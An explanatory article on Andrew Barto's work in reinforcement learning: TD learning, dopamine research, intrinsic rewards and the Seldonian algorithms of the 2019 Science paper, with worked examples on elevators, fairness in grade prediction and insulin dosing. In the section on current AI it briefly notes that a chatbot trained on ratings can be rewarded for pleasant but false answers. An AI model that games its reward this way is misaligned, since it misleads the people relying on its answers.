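# Andrew Barto on reinforcement learning, Seldonian algorithms and responsible deployment

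## Barto's career and the basics of reinforcement learning

Andrew Barto (born 1948) is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. With Richard Sutton, his first doctoral student, he developed modern reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error from a number that measures how good the outcome was. On 5 March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave the two its 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for "developing the conceptual and ..." (ACM, 2025).

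Companies now use reinforcement learning to train the chatbots they release to the public. Barto, a founder of the method, used his award interviews to criticize how companies release these chatbots, and newspapers covered the criticism. The coverage that ACM lists includes a Financial Times story headlined "Turing Award winners warn over unsafe deployment of AI models". Barto had also worked on the problem, co-authoring a 2019 paper in *Science* on algorithms that limit the probability of behavior a user has ruled out. But he is not an industry insider; he retired in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT appeared, and his expertise is in how such systems learn.

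### How reinforcement learning works

In a ten-story office building, a controller picks the floor where an empty elevator will wait for the next call. In reinforcement learning, the controller is the agent, the system that acts and learns. After each call it receives a reward signal, a number that it learns to make as large as possible over time. Here the number is minus the seconds the passenger waited, so a wait of 20 seconds gives −20. The rule that produces the number is the reward function, and whoever writes it sets the agent's goal. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance "at ten to nine, wait in the lobby".

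Moving the empty car to the lobby brings no immediate reward, but it helps later, when people arrive for work. To take this into account, the agent needs to estimate the value of each situation, which is the total future reward predicted from it. Suppose that ten people will come into the lobby one after another, and that the car returns to its waiting floor after every trip. If it waits on the tenth floor, each person waits 20 seconds and the value is −200. If it waits in the lobby, each person waits 2 seconds for the doors and the value is −20. An agent with good estimates of both values will send the car down before anyone presses a button.

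A reward of −20 doesn't indicate which floor would have been better. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, someone would have to label each moment of the day with the correct floor, and the system would then reduce its error, the difference between its answer and the correct one. Reinforcement learning needs no such labels, so it is useful where nobody knows the correct answer. Philip Thomas, a former student of Barto's, gives a medical example in UMass Amherst's *Positive Reinforcement* (2025). People can tell a computer which handwritten marks are an "A", but not exactly how much insulin a patient with type 1 diabetes should inject. They can, however, measure how close the patient's blood glucose stays to the target.

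In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Barto compares the feedback in reinforcement learning to a website's score for a film, based on the percentage of critics who liked it. The score doesn't show what the film should have been, so a filmmaker who wants higher scores has to make different films and see how they do. Barto therefore thinks "trial and error" is a misleading name, because the process involves no error in the supervised-learning sense, and he would prefer "trial-and-evaluation".

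Rewarding an agent doesn't require knowing what it did. In *Reinforcement Learning*, an essay looking back on forty years of work, Barto (2019) points out that one can judge an arm movement without knowing the nerve signals that produced it. He considers this a likely reason why reinforcement learning matters so much in the nervous system.

Nobody tells a reinforcement learning agent which actions are good, so it has to find them by trying them, and it must sometimes choose an action that it does not currently rate best. Researchers call this exploration, and they call the use of what the agent has already learned exploitation. One of the simplest methods of balancing the two is to take the best-rated action most of the time and another one now and then. A poor choice wastes only computing time in a simulator, but in a real building passengers wait in the lobby while an elevator controller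 tries parking on the sixth floor. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, gives trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two features that most distinguish reinforcement learning.

### Klopf's hypothesis and the Amherst project

Barto came to these questions through biology. As a mathematics student at the University of Michigan, he discovered neural networks through Michael Arbib's *Brains, Machines, and Mathematics*, which he found in the undergraduate library, according to the university's *Winning the “Nobel Prize” of computing*. He earned his bachelor's degree in 1970 and stayed for a doctorate in computer science, which he completed in 1975 with a thesis on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that follow local rules). He first encountered the dilemma between exploration and exploitation in a course taught by John Holland, who developed genetic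 algorithms, an optimization method modeled on natural selection.

In 1977 Barto moved to Amherst as a postdoctoral researcher. Arbib and two colleagues there had funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research to examine a theory by A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Klopf thought that an organism tries to maximize something like pleasure, and that each neuron in its brain does too. Most physiologists saw homeostasis, the tendency of a body to keep its temperature and other variables steady, as the basis of living systems, but Klopf considered it only a subgoal. He proposed that neurons follow a local version of the "law of effect", which the psychologist Edward Thorndike had stated for whole animals. Under Thorndike's law, responses followed by satisfaction become more likely in the same situation, and responses followed by discomfort become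 less likely. Klopf applied the same principle to how connections between neurons strengthen or weaken.

In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a joint interview with Sutton in Communications of the ACM, Barto recalls that "it was a kind of a crazy idea" because people at the time treated neurons as logic gates. Sutton had found Klopf's writing in the library at Stanford, where he was studying psychology, and had written to him. Klopf suggested Amherst, and Sutton arrived in 1978. Barto and Sutton had about five years with almost no obligations, as the Air Force, and later the National Science Foundation, asked only for reports.

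Barto writes in Communications of the ACM that not all of Klopf's theory held up, but that Klopf was right to observe that a system which maximizes reward differs from one which corrects errors, and that machine learning had largely lost sight of the first kind. The claim about single neurons is still open. In the 2019 essay Barto says that research on the brain's reward system does not directly support it, though he cites a 2018 experiment on mice that makes it more plausible. Vivek Athalye and colleagues monitored groups of neurons and, whenever these produced a chosen pattern of activity, stimulated the cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. The pattern then became more frequent. Barto acknowledges that Klopf's hypothesis would explain this, but that others would too. When he says the work has "amply demonstrated" the hypothesis's scientific merit, he is best read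 as judging the research that the hypothesis started.

### An old idea and an unfashionable one

Barto and Sutton also read the history of the subject and found that others had explored similar ideas earlier, which Barto acknowledges in the title of his article by referring to rediscovery. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" for a machine. When the machine had no fixed rule for what to do next, it would pick an action at random and enter it tentatively in its table of rules. A pain signal would cancel all tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them permanent. In 1954 Marvin Minsky wrote a doctoral thesis on a neural network that learned from reinforcement, and Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley simulated one on a digital computer. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from later in the decade, improved by playing against itself. It learned a formula for scoring board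 positions by moving the score of the current position closer to the scores of later positions in the game. Sutton later refined this idea in temporal-difference learning, a method for predicting future reward.

In the 2019 essay, Barto says this promising line of research died out partly because researchers thought they were still following it. In their next paper, Farley and Clark turned to pattern recognition, which does not require reinforcement learning. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff described their error-correcting network as a case of "trial and error", although its training relied on known correct answers. Meanwhile, most of the field moved away from learning altogether and toward symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic.

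The work in Amherst was "extremely unfashionable" when it began, Barto says in Axios' *Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners* (2025). Few people cited the early papers. "We had the luxury of being able to be unfashionable", he says in Communications of the ACM's *A Rewarding Line of Work*, and he credits this to funding that didn't require a product.

He became an associate professor in 1982 and a full professor in 1991, and headed the computer science department from 2007 to 2011. During these years he and others tied reinforcement learning to established mathematics, especially the theory of optimal control, which deals with making the best sequence of decisions when chance affects the results. He wanted specialists in those subjects to be able to read the work and contribute to it. He and Sutton spent about five years on a textbook with the same purpose, *Reinforcement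 Learning: An Introduction*, which MIT Press published in 1998. The much larger second edition (Sutton and Barto, 2018) adds chapters on psychology and neuroscience and is dedicated to Klopf's memory. By the time of the Turing Award, the book had been cited more than 75,000 times.

Barto says he keeps up only "a little bit" with his former students' projects. He hopes to spend his share of the $1 million prize, which Google funds, on fellowships for graduate students at Amherst.

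### Students and laboratory

Barto had 27 doctoral students, according to UMass Amherst, and several of them shaped the field as much as his own papers did. Sutton's 1984 dissertation introduced temporal-difference learning. Charles Anderson, who finished in 1986, combined reinforcement learning with backpropagation, the standard way of training multilayer neural networks. Barto regards this work as the ancestor of deep reinforcement learning, which produced most of the field's well-known results of the past decade. Satinder Singh, also known as Satinder Singh Baveja, finished in 1993 and leads a reinforcement learning research group at Michigan, Barto's old university.

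Robert Crites (1996) worked on a bigger version of the elevator problem, with four cars and ten floors. He estimated that the system had more than 10²² possible states. Dynamic programming, the classical method for such problems, repeatedly goes through every state, so it could never have finished. Crites instead had each of several controllers practice in a simulator for the equivalent of 60,000 hours of elevator operation, which took four days on a 1990s workstation. In the simulator, the learned policy did better than the best hand-designed control method the group knew of.

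The result also surprised Barto because the agent had learned without being given the probabilities that governed the simulated building. The theory of the time seemed to require them, but when Barto tried to write them down, he could not, because they arose from too many interacting events, such as people arriving, pressing buttons and getting out. The agent had instead learned from a program that produced examples of what might happen next, and such a program is often much easier to write than a full table of probabilities. Nobody knows how the policy would have done with real passengers, because Crites took an unrelated job as soon as he had his doctorate and the group never approached an elevator company.

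Thomas (2015) studied what an agent might do wrong once it leaves the simulator, and became the lead author of the *Science* paper. He also took over the laboratory that Barto had co-founded, formerly the Adaptive Networks Laboratory and now the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. According to UMass Amherst's *Philip Thomas*, he directed it from 2017 to 2026, remains an affiliate, and now heads a different laboratory, which studies computational theories of mind and the well-being of AI agents. This appears to leave Bruno Castro da Silva, another of Barto's doctoral students and a co-author of the *Science* paper, in charge of the Autonomous Learning Laboratory. However, he gives his title as co-director in *Bruno Castro da Silva*, and the laboratory's website still lists both names.

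### Reinforcement learning in current AI

The public first took notice of reinforcement learning in 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo combined reinforcement learning with deep neural networks and a search through possible moves. Go suits reinforcement learning well because the program can play any number of games against itself, and the rules determine who has won, which leaves little room for dispute about the reward function.

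Chatbots are a harder case because no rule determines whether an answer is good. A large language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and a reward signal derived from their judgments adjusts the model toward the kind of answers they prefer. ChatGPT was trained in these two phases, according to ACM.

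More recently, developers have added training on problems with checkable answers, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, a computer checks the result, and a correct result earns a reward. Nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer, so this is evaluation without instruction in Barto's sense. Because a verdict of right or wrong doesn't directly show how to change the network, developers use policy-gradient methods, to which Barto and Sutton contributed. The model produces many answers, and the method makes those that earned more reward more probable. NASA's *Module 8*, a May 2026 lecture in a series on AI, traces reinforcement learning from game-playing programs to RLHF and RLVR and gives it a "central role" in modern language models. Brodsky, in *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates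 AI's future*, an interview with Barto for IBM, credits it with the models' ability to reason. Sutton accepts that language models use reinforcement learning tools, but thinks "reasoning" is the wrong word for what the models do.

Barto and Sutton did not build any of these systems, which depend as much on deep neural networks, developed by other people, as on reinforcement learning. Like the early work, though, the systems depend on the reward function. Barto wrote in 2019 that an application succeeds only as far as this function captures what its designer wants. AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning the game, whereas a chatbot that learns from people's ratings can be rewarded for an answer that is pleasant but false.

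## Theory and brain studies: prediction, dopamine and the source of rewards

An elevator controller may make several decisions before the next passenger arrives, and the reward doesn't show which of them helped. A checkers program that loses after forty moves has the same problem, because any of them could have been the mistake. Minsky named this the credit assignment problem in 1961. Temporal-difference (TD) learning deals with it by having the agent keep a running prediction of future reward and use changes in that prediction as feedback before the reward arrives.

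### Learning from the next prediction

A commuter expects to get home in 30 minutes and meets a traffic jam after five. The commuter can already conclude that 30 minutes was too low, without waiting for the end of the drive. A TD agent does something similar. It compares the value of one situation with the value of the next, counts any reward it received in between, and calls the gap the TD error:

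error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V(now) and V(next) are the two values, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes one step later counts for 90% as much. The agent then moves V(now) a fraction α (alpha) of the way toward the new estimate:

new V(now) = old V(now) + α × error

Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that the formula follows from the definition of value. With discounting, the value of a situation is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, and everything after the first term is γ times the value of the next situation. Correct predictions must therefore satisfy V(now) = r + γV(next), and the error measures how far two successive predictions are from satisfying this equation.

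Early in learning both predictions are wrong, but the later estimate tends to be more accurate because it includes a reward that the agent has actually received. Barto describes using it to correct the earlier prediction as "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". Under fairly general conditions the predictions converge to the correct values. The method also needs little memory, since the agent only has to remember the previous step. An agent that waited for the final outcome would have to store every prediction until then.

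Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a reward of 1 always follows. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let the value of the light start at 0. No earlier signal predicts the light, so the value just before it stays at 0.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the reward | Value of the light afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
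| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 |

On the first trial the reward is unexpected, so the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises halfway, to 0.5. On the second trial the light raises the prediction from 0 to 0.5, an error of 0.5, and the reward exceeds that prediction by 0.5. After many trials the whole error occurs at the light rather than at the reward. If the reward then fails to come, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. When several events lead up to a reward, the error moves back through them over repeated trials until it reaches the earliest event that predicts the reward.

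Barto credits this learning rule to Sutton's dissertation. Sutton (1988) later argued that TD methods learn faster and predict more accurately than conventional ones.

### Actor, critic and dynamic programming

Barto helped turn this way of predicting into a way of learning to act. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) had their system try to balance a hinged pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, which could come long after the push that caused the failure.

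The system had two parts, which researchers now call the actor and the critic. The critic learned to predict failure through TD learning, and the actor learned which way to push in each situation. When the pole began to tip, the critic predicted a worse outcome, which produced a negative TD error well before the pole fell. The critic used this error to correct its prediction, and the actor used it to make its last push less likely in that situation. A positive error made the push more likely, and an outcome exactly as good as predicted changed nothing.

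The researchers compared their system with BOXES, a 1968 program by Donald Michie and Roger Chambers. BOXES sorted the positions and speeds of the cart and pole into boxes and recorded, for each box, how long the pole had stayed up after a push in each direction. It therefore learned only when the pole fell, whereas the actor-critic system also learned during each attempt. In simulation, the actor-critic system learned to balance the pole for much longer than BOXES did.

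Barto also worked on the connection between TD learning and dynamic programming, the method that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s for finding the best sequence of decisions. The usual version starts from the last decision and works backward, so each step can use the answers for later ones. A learning agent experiences time forward, which made the method seem irrelevant to learning, but the agent can get the same effect by going through the same situations many times, since each pass carries information about later rewards one step back. Barto credits Paul Werbos and Christopher Watkins with the research behind the connection, which he then developed in papers with Watkins, Sutton and others. In the 2019 essay Barto says he was surprised that Bellman and Samuel, whose checkers program used a closely related method in the same decade, apparently never cited each other.

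Crites took the idea for his elevator study from Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon, which learned in the early 1990s to play backgammon at close to the level of the strongest grandmasters. Backgammon also has far too many positions for dynamic programming. A million or more games against itself were enough for TD-Gammon because its training concentrated on positions that came up in play. Such an agent learns little about situations it rarely meets, which hardly matters in backgammon but is a problem where a rare situation is dangerous.

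### Dopamine and its interpretation

Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Researchers at first expected signals related to movement, because a loss of dopamine causes the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. But when a monkey reached for a piece of apple, the neurons fired after the movement, as the neuroscientist Ali Mohebi told Middlebrooks (2024) in *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role*.

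In later experiments a light or sound came shortly before a drop of juice. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the monkey got the juice. Once it had learned what the cue meant, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the experimenters withheld the juice, the neurons fired more slowly than normal at the moment it was due. These findings match the three results of the worked example, in which the error at the reward disappears, an error at the cue replaces it, and a missing reward gives a negative error.

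Barto made the comparison in his 1995 chapter by following the TD error through a task like Schultz's, in which a monkey reaches for a morsel of food, picks it up and puts it in its mouth. He suggested that dopamine neurons might do both jobs that the TD error does in an actor-critic system, correcting predictions and strengthening or weakening actions. In a companion chapter, he and two colleagues proposed how the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, might carry this out. He also warned against equating the actor with the whole animal, which probably contains many such systems, only some of which directly control its movements.

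Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague presented the TD interpretation in *Science* in 1997, and it became the standard account. In the *Communications of the ACM* interview, Sutton says Barto "was a key part of getting the connections right". Barto is more modest and calls the connection "really obvious when you see the data".

The match is impressive because Sutton and Barto developed the algorithm years before these experiments, without knowing how dopamine neurons behave. In 2019, Barto called it almost universally accepted that bursts of dopamine activity convey errors in predicting reward, but said only that evidence supports the idea that these "might be TD errors". The two claims differ because Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's 1972 theory of animal learning also relies on prediction errors. That theory treats each trial as a single event, so it cannot explain when during a trial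 the error occurs.

Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, disputes both claims. In a 2022 paper in *Science*, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what caused it. For example, a bell might ring before every meal but also at many other times, so that a meal is unlikely after any given ring even though the bell preceded every meal. In their account, the brain compares how often the bell preceded meals with how often it rings anyway, and dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. In one test, mice received sugar water at random moments with no cue. Their dopamine response to these rewards grew with experience, which a standard TD model does not predict.

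Defenders of TD learning replied with experiments. Lechen Qian and colleagues (*Nature Neuroscience*, 2025) taught mice that an odor predicted a reward, then added extra rewards. The dopamine response to the odor fell when the extra rewards came without warning, but not when a second odor came before them. The retrospective model could not explain this difference, but a TD model could if the researchers gave it a suitable way of representing the time between trials. This is good evidence that TD learning can withstand the challenge, although the theory becomes harder to refute when researchers can choose how the model divides up time.

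Namboodiri himself told Middlebrooks that TD learning is the best-established view and that he teaches it to graduate students. He also described a puzzle that his own theory doesn't solve. When a lever appears shortly before food, some rats go to where the food will arrive, while others go to the lever and bite it. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, yet drug studies suggest that dopamine matters for only one of the two kinds of learning. The dispute is still open, and a single theory may not be able to explain everything dopamine does.

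TD learning works in computers whichever side is right. Confirming the theory would not make an artificial agent safer either, because the TD error trains an agent toward whatever its reward signal measures. Even animals with no unmet needs will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which does them no good.

### Intrinsic motivation

TD learning takes the reward function as given, but Barto also studied where reward functions come from, mainly with his former student Satinder Singh. An animal's brain produces its own reward signals, and food is only one trigger for them, whereas textbook diagrams show the reward coming from the agent's environment.

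The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things the animal has learned to associate with meeting them. But in experiments, hungry rats sometimes chose to explore an unfamiliar space rather than eat, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Babies also explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, and Barto and his colleagues concluded that it must have evolved.

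In their 2004 paper *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez gave an artificial agent a simple form of intrinsic motivation. The agent lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. When the light or sound changed, the agent received an intrinsic reward proportional to 1 − p, where p was the probability its model had assigned to that event, so more surprising events brought larger rewards. As the agent learned to bring an event about, p rose, the reward faded and the agent moved on to something else. The idea came from dopamine neurons, which also respond to new sights and sounds until these become familiar.

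The monkey cried out only if the room was dark, the music was on and the bell rang, which took 14 actions in the right order. The agent first learned to work the light, then used that skill in learning to play the music, and kept building on its skills until it could make the monkey cry out. In another test, the agent received an outside reward only when the monkey cried out. Averaged over 100 runs, agents with intrinsic reward learned this task much faster than agents without it. But the designers had decided in advance that light and sound were interesting, and in a room full of irrelevant flashing lights the agent might have learned very little from the same reward.

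### The best reward for a limited agent

In later work the researchers let a search choose the reward function. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the optimal reward function as the one that gives an agent the highest expected evolutionary fitness:

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all reward functions r in the set R

An agent with reward function r spends its life in an environment drawn at random, and h is the history of that life. F scores the history for fitness, for instance by the amount of food eaten, and E is the average over many environments and lives. "Arg max" means choosing the r with the highest average score. The agent learns only from r, while F is used to judge which r is best. R, the set of candidate reward functions, includes one whose reward is fitness itself, so the best r always does at least as well as that one and sometimes does better.

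*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues that reuses the 2004 title, reports a simulation in which the difference was large. A bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has just checked. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

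When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it ate an average of 1.1 worms, because its model kept predicting food where it had found food before. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not recently taken in its current position. With this reward, the bird searched the corridors systematically and ate 408.7 worms.

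In one of the 2009 simulations, fitness depended only on eating, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions the researchers tried, every one that beat the best purely hunger-based reward included a penalty for thirst. Some other functions made drinking so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough. Singh and colleagues concluded that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation differ only in degree, according to how directly the rewarded behavior leads to evolutionary success.

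Singh and Lewis then applied the idea to engineering with Jonathan Sorg, without Barto. Engineers usually give an agent their own goal as its reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that a limited agent should often get a different reward, suited to its limits. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. An altered reward helped at intermediate planning depths, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning would. The benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm.

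A reward function that looks wrong may thus be a sensible correction for a weak agent, and it may stop being useful when the agent improves. Giving the agent a better memory can also help. In the version where the bird could not see the worm, Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that remembered which corridors it had checked. It ate about 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the forgetful bird with the best altered reward.

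The original studies searched for such rewards by trying thousands of candidates one after another, up to 54,000 in one experiment. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that this exhaustive search does not scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that gradually adjusts the reward function during the agent's life. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) replaces the central search with a simulation in which agents inherit reward functions from their parents with small mutations, reproduce, and die of hunger or old age.

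The fitness function is the harder problem in building a safe system. The researchers could state their goal exactly and measure it easily by counting worms. A designer who can measure the true goal only roughly would get a reward function suited to the rough measure, however good the search. Barto's optimal reward also maximizes average fitness, which a few disastrous lifetimes among hundreds of good ones would barely change. An insulin pump that learns from experience would need a limit on the chance of a dangerous dose, and a high average score does not provide one.

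## Controlled experiments: Seldonian algorithms

A doctor can recognize a dangerous low in a patient's blood-sugar record, but usually can't tell in advance which insulin pump settings would cause one. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas, da Silva, Barto and colleagues, proposes that users in this position should only have to define the behavior they want to avoid and set a limit on its probability. The learning algorithm's designer would be responsible for making sure the algorithm respects that limit.

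The researchers named such algorithms after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics require certainty, which leaves robots unable to act because they can never be sure that nobody will come to harm. Seldon's remedy is to reason about safety in probabilities. (A loosely worded sentence in Stanford News may leave readers thinking that Seldon proclaimed the laws, which are Asimov's own.)

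### Why a penalty is not enough

In the standard approach, a learning algorithm searches for the solution with the highest score:

θ* = arg max f(θ), over all solutions θ in the set Θ

Here θ (theta) is a possible solution, such as a policy or a formula for predicting grades, and f measures how well it performs. A user who wants to rule out some behavior can either remove the offending solutions from Θ, which requires knowing which ones they are, or subtract a penalty from f.

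Thomas and colleagues show the difficulty with simulated job applicants. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and each résumé score equals the applicant's aptitude plus random noise. The groups are the same size and the data contain no bias. Linear regression, which fits the line with the smallest average squared error, predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score. Its predictions therefore average 0.67 instead of 1 for group A, and −0.67 instead of −1 for group B. The gap between the two average errors is 0.67. More data would not close this gap, because the most accurate line produces it. Hiding the applicants' group from the algorithm doesn't help either, since the line never used it.

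A penalty on the gap needs a weight, λ (lambda), that sets how much the penalty matters relative to accuracy. In this example, a weight of about 4.9 reduces the average gap to 0.1, but the researchers found this weight by running simulations with far more data than a user would have. Even a well-chosen weight can fail on a small data set, where a large gap may look like zero by chance.

### A goal for the designer

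The Seldonian approach replaces the search for a solution with a search for an algorithm:

arg max f(a), over all algorithms a in the set A, such that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ for each constraint

D is the training data, and a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns after training on D. The function g measures undesirable behavior, and any value above 0 is unacceptable. Pr means probability, and δ (delta) is the highest acceptable probability of getting an unacceptable solution. Each constraint has its own g and δ. For the job applicants, a user could set g to the size of the gap minus 0.1, and δ to 0.05.

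The 5% is a probability over the training data, which is the only thing here that varies by chance. Any particular solution either breaks the constraint or doesn't. If many users each collected their own data and ran the algorithm, at most about 5% of them would get a formula with too large a gap, and it would stay unfair for as long as they kept it. A user who wants to limit how often something happens has to build that limit into g, for instance by making g positive whenever a classifier's chance of calling a malignant tumor benign exceeds 0.1%.

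Because the constraint applies to the algorithm, the designer has to make sure, before anyone uses the algorithm, that the constraint holds for any g a user might choose from a broad class. The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any solution. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* argues that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how a better design would have let the user prevent it, not what the user did wrong. It accepts that this makes the designer's work harder.

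### The safety test

The paper's regression algorithm randomly splits the data, using 20% to choose a candidate solution and 80% to test it. The candidate is the most accurate solution that the algorithm predicts will pass the test. The algorithm then uses the test data to compute an upper bound on g, which the true g will exceed with a probability of at most δ. If the bound is 0 or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

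The split matters because a candidate chosen for looking fair on some data will tend to look fairer on the same data than it is. Testing the candidate on fresh data removes this overestimate.

The strictest version of the test relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of data within a known range:

upper bound = observed mean + b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here b is the width of the range and m is the number of samples. Suppose measurements of g lie between −1 and 1, so b = 2, and δ = 0.05. A candidate has an observed mean of −0.05, which looks acceptable. With 1,000 samples, the formula adds a margin of 0.077, so the upper bound is about +0.027 and the candidate fails. With 5,000 samples and the same mean, the margin shrinks to 0.035 and the candidate passes with a bound of about −0.015. At this mean, it needs roughly 2,400 samples to pass. Tightening δ to 0.01 raises the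 bound for 5,000 samples only slightly, to about −0.007, so the candidate would still pass.

An unacceptable candidate passes the safety test only if the computed bound falls below the true value of g. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds even if the algorithm chooses candidates poorly, although poor choices make "No Solution Found" more likely.

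Hoeffding's inequality holds even for very unusual data, so an algorithm that uses it needs a lot of data. In the job applicant example, the algorithm needed about 300,000 applicants to return a solution more than half the time. A version using Student's t-test, a standard statistical test, needed about 10,000. The t-test assumes that averages follow a bell curve, which is usually approximately but not exactly true. The researchers call an algorithm that relies on such reasonable but false assumptions "quasi-Seldonian". They defend the compromise on the grounds that high-risk medical research uses the same tests, but they want designers to state the assumptions openly.

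### Predicting students' grades

In the first experiment, algorithms used nine entrance exam scores to predict the grade point averages of 43,303 students in Brazil over their first three semesters. The researchers trained each algorithm on all students but one, predicted that student's average, and repeated this for every student. Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) all overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The gap between the average errors for men and women was 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. Three variants of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, with a limit of 0.05 on the gap and δ = 0.05, had gaps of 0.01 to 0.03. Their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

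This is good evidence that the method can remove a real gap with little loss of accuracy. It is weak evidence for the 95% guarantee, because the 43,303 runs used almost identical training sets and so amount to little more than one trial. An ordinary penalty with a weight of 1 also met the limit on average, with a gap of 0.04. With a weight of 0.1 the gap was 0.26, so a user would have had to know which weight to choose.

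The second experiment tested the guarantee more directly. The algorithms predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0. The researchers ran 250 trials for each size of training set, drawing new students each time. They repeated the experiment with five definitions of fairness from earlier research.

| Definition | What should be similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Lower share at least 80% of the higher |
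| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of strong students wrongly predicted to fall short | Difference of 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weak students wrongly predicted to reach 3.0 | Difference of 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | 0.35 |

The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the chosen limit in fewer than 5% of trials under every definition. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, two leading methods for training fair classifiers, each failed under at least one definition. The comparison is partly uneven, because Fairness Constraints targets only disparate impact and the available Fairlearn code covered only demographic parity and equalized odds. But when the training set was small, both methods also often returned unfair classifiers under the definitions they were built for. With small training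 sets, the Seldonian algorithms often returned no classifier or a less accurate one.

The two groups of simulated job applicants differ by 2 points in average aptitude, so no formula can give both groups the same average prediction and the same average error. A Seldonian algorithm given both constraints should return "No Solution Found".

### Insulin doses in a simulator

The third experiment applied the method to reinforcement learning. Its simulated patients came from a program that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in early tests of diabetes treatments. Before each meal, a calculator recommends a dose of insulin:

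dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

A doctor has to estimate the settings CF and CR for each patient. Suppose CF is 12, CR is 10 and the target is 108 mg/dL. A person with a blood glucose of 132 mg/dL who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates gets 2 + 6 = 8 units. If CR is 8.5, the dose rises to about 9 units. In the simulator, values of CR that low often led to hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

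The simulated patient began with a range of settings like one a doctor might propose, and used a random pair from it each day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges, judging each mainly by the days whose settings had fallen inside it. Because there were so few ranges, the researchers tested them all on the same data and divided the 5% allowance for error among the tests. The constraint was that a new range must not cause more low blood sugar than the original.

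Over 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made a change that increased low blood sugar. It made its first changes after as little as one month of data, and with five months it always found a change to make. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, gave three to six months. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its reward function penalized low blood sugar. It became safe in about 95% of trials at around 75 days, about when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return solutions frequently, so the guarantee added little to the patient's wait. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm's perfect record depended on a rough model of the patient, which the researchers used to reduce noise. Without that model, some changes increased low blood sugar, though in well under 5% of trials. The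 failure rate also stayed below the limit for all ten adults in the simulator.

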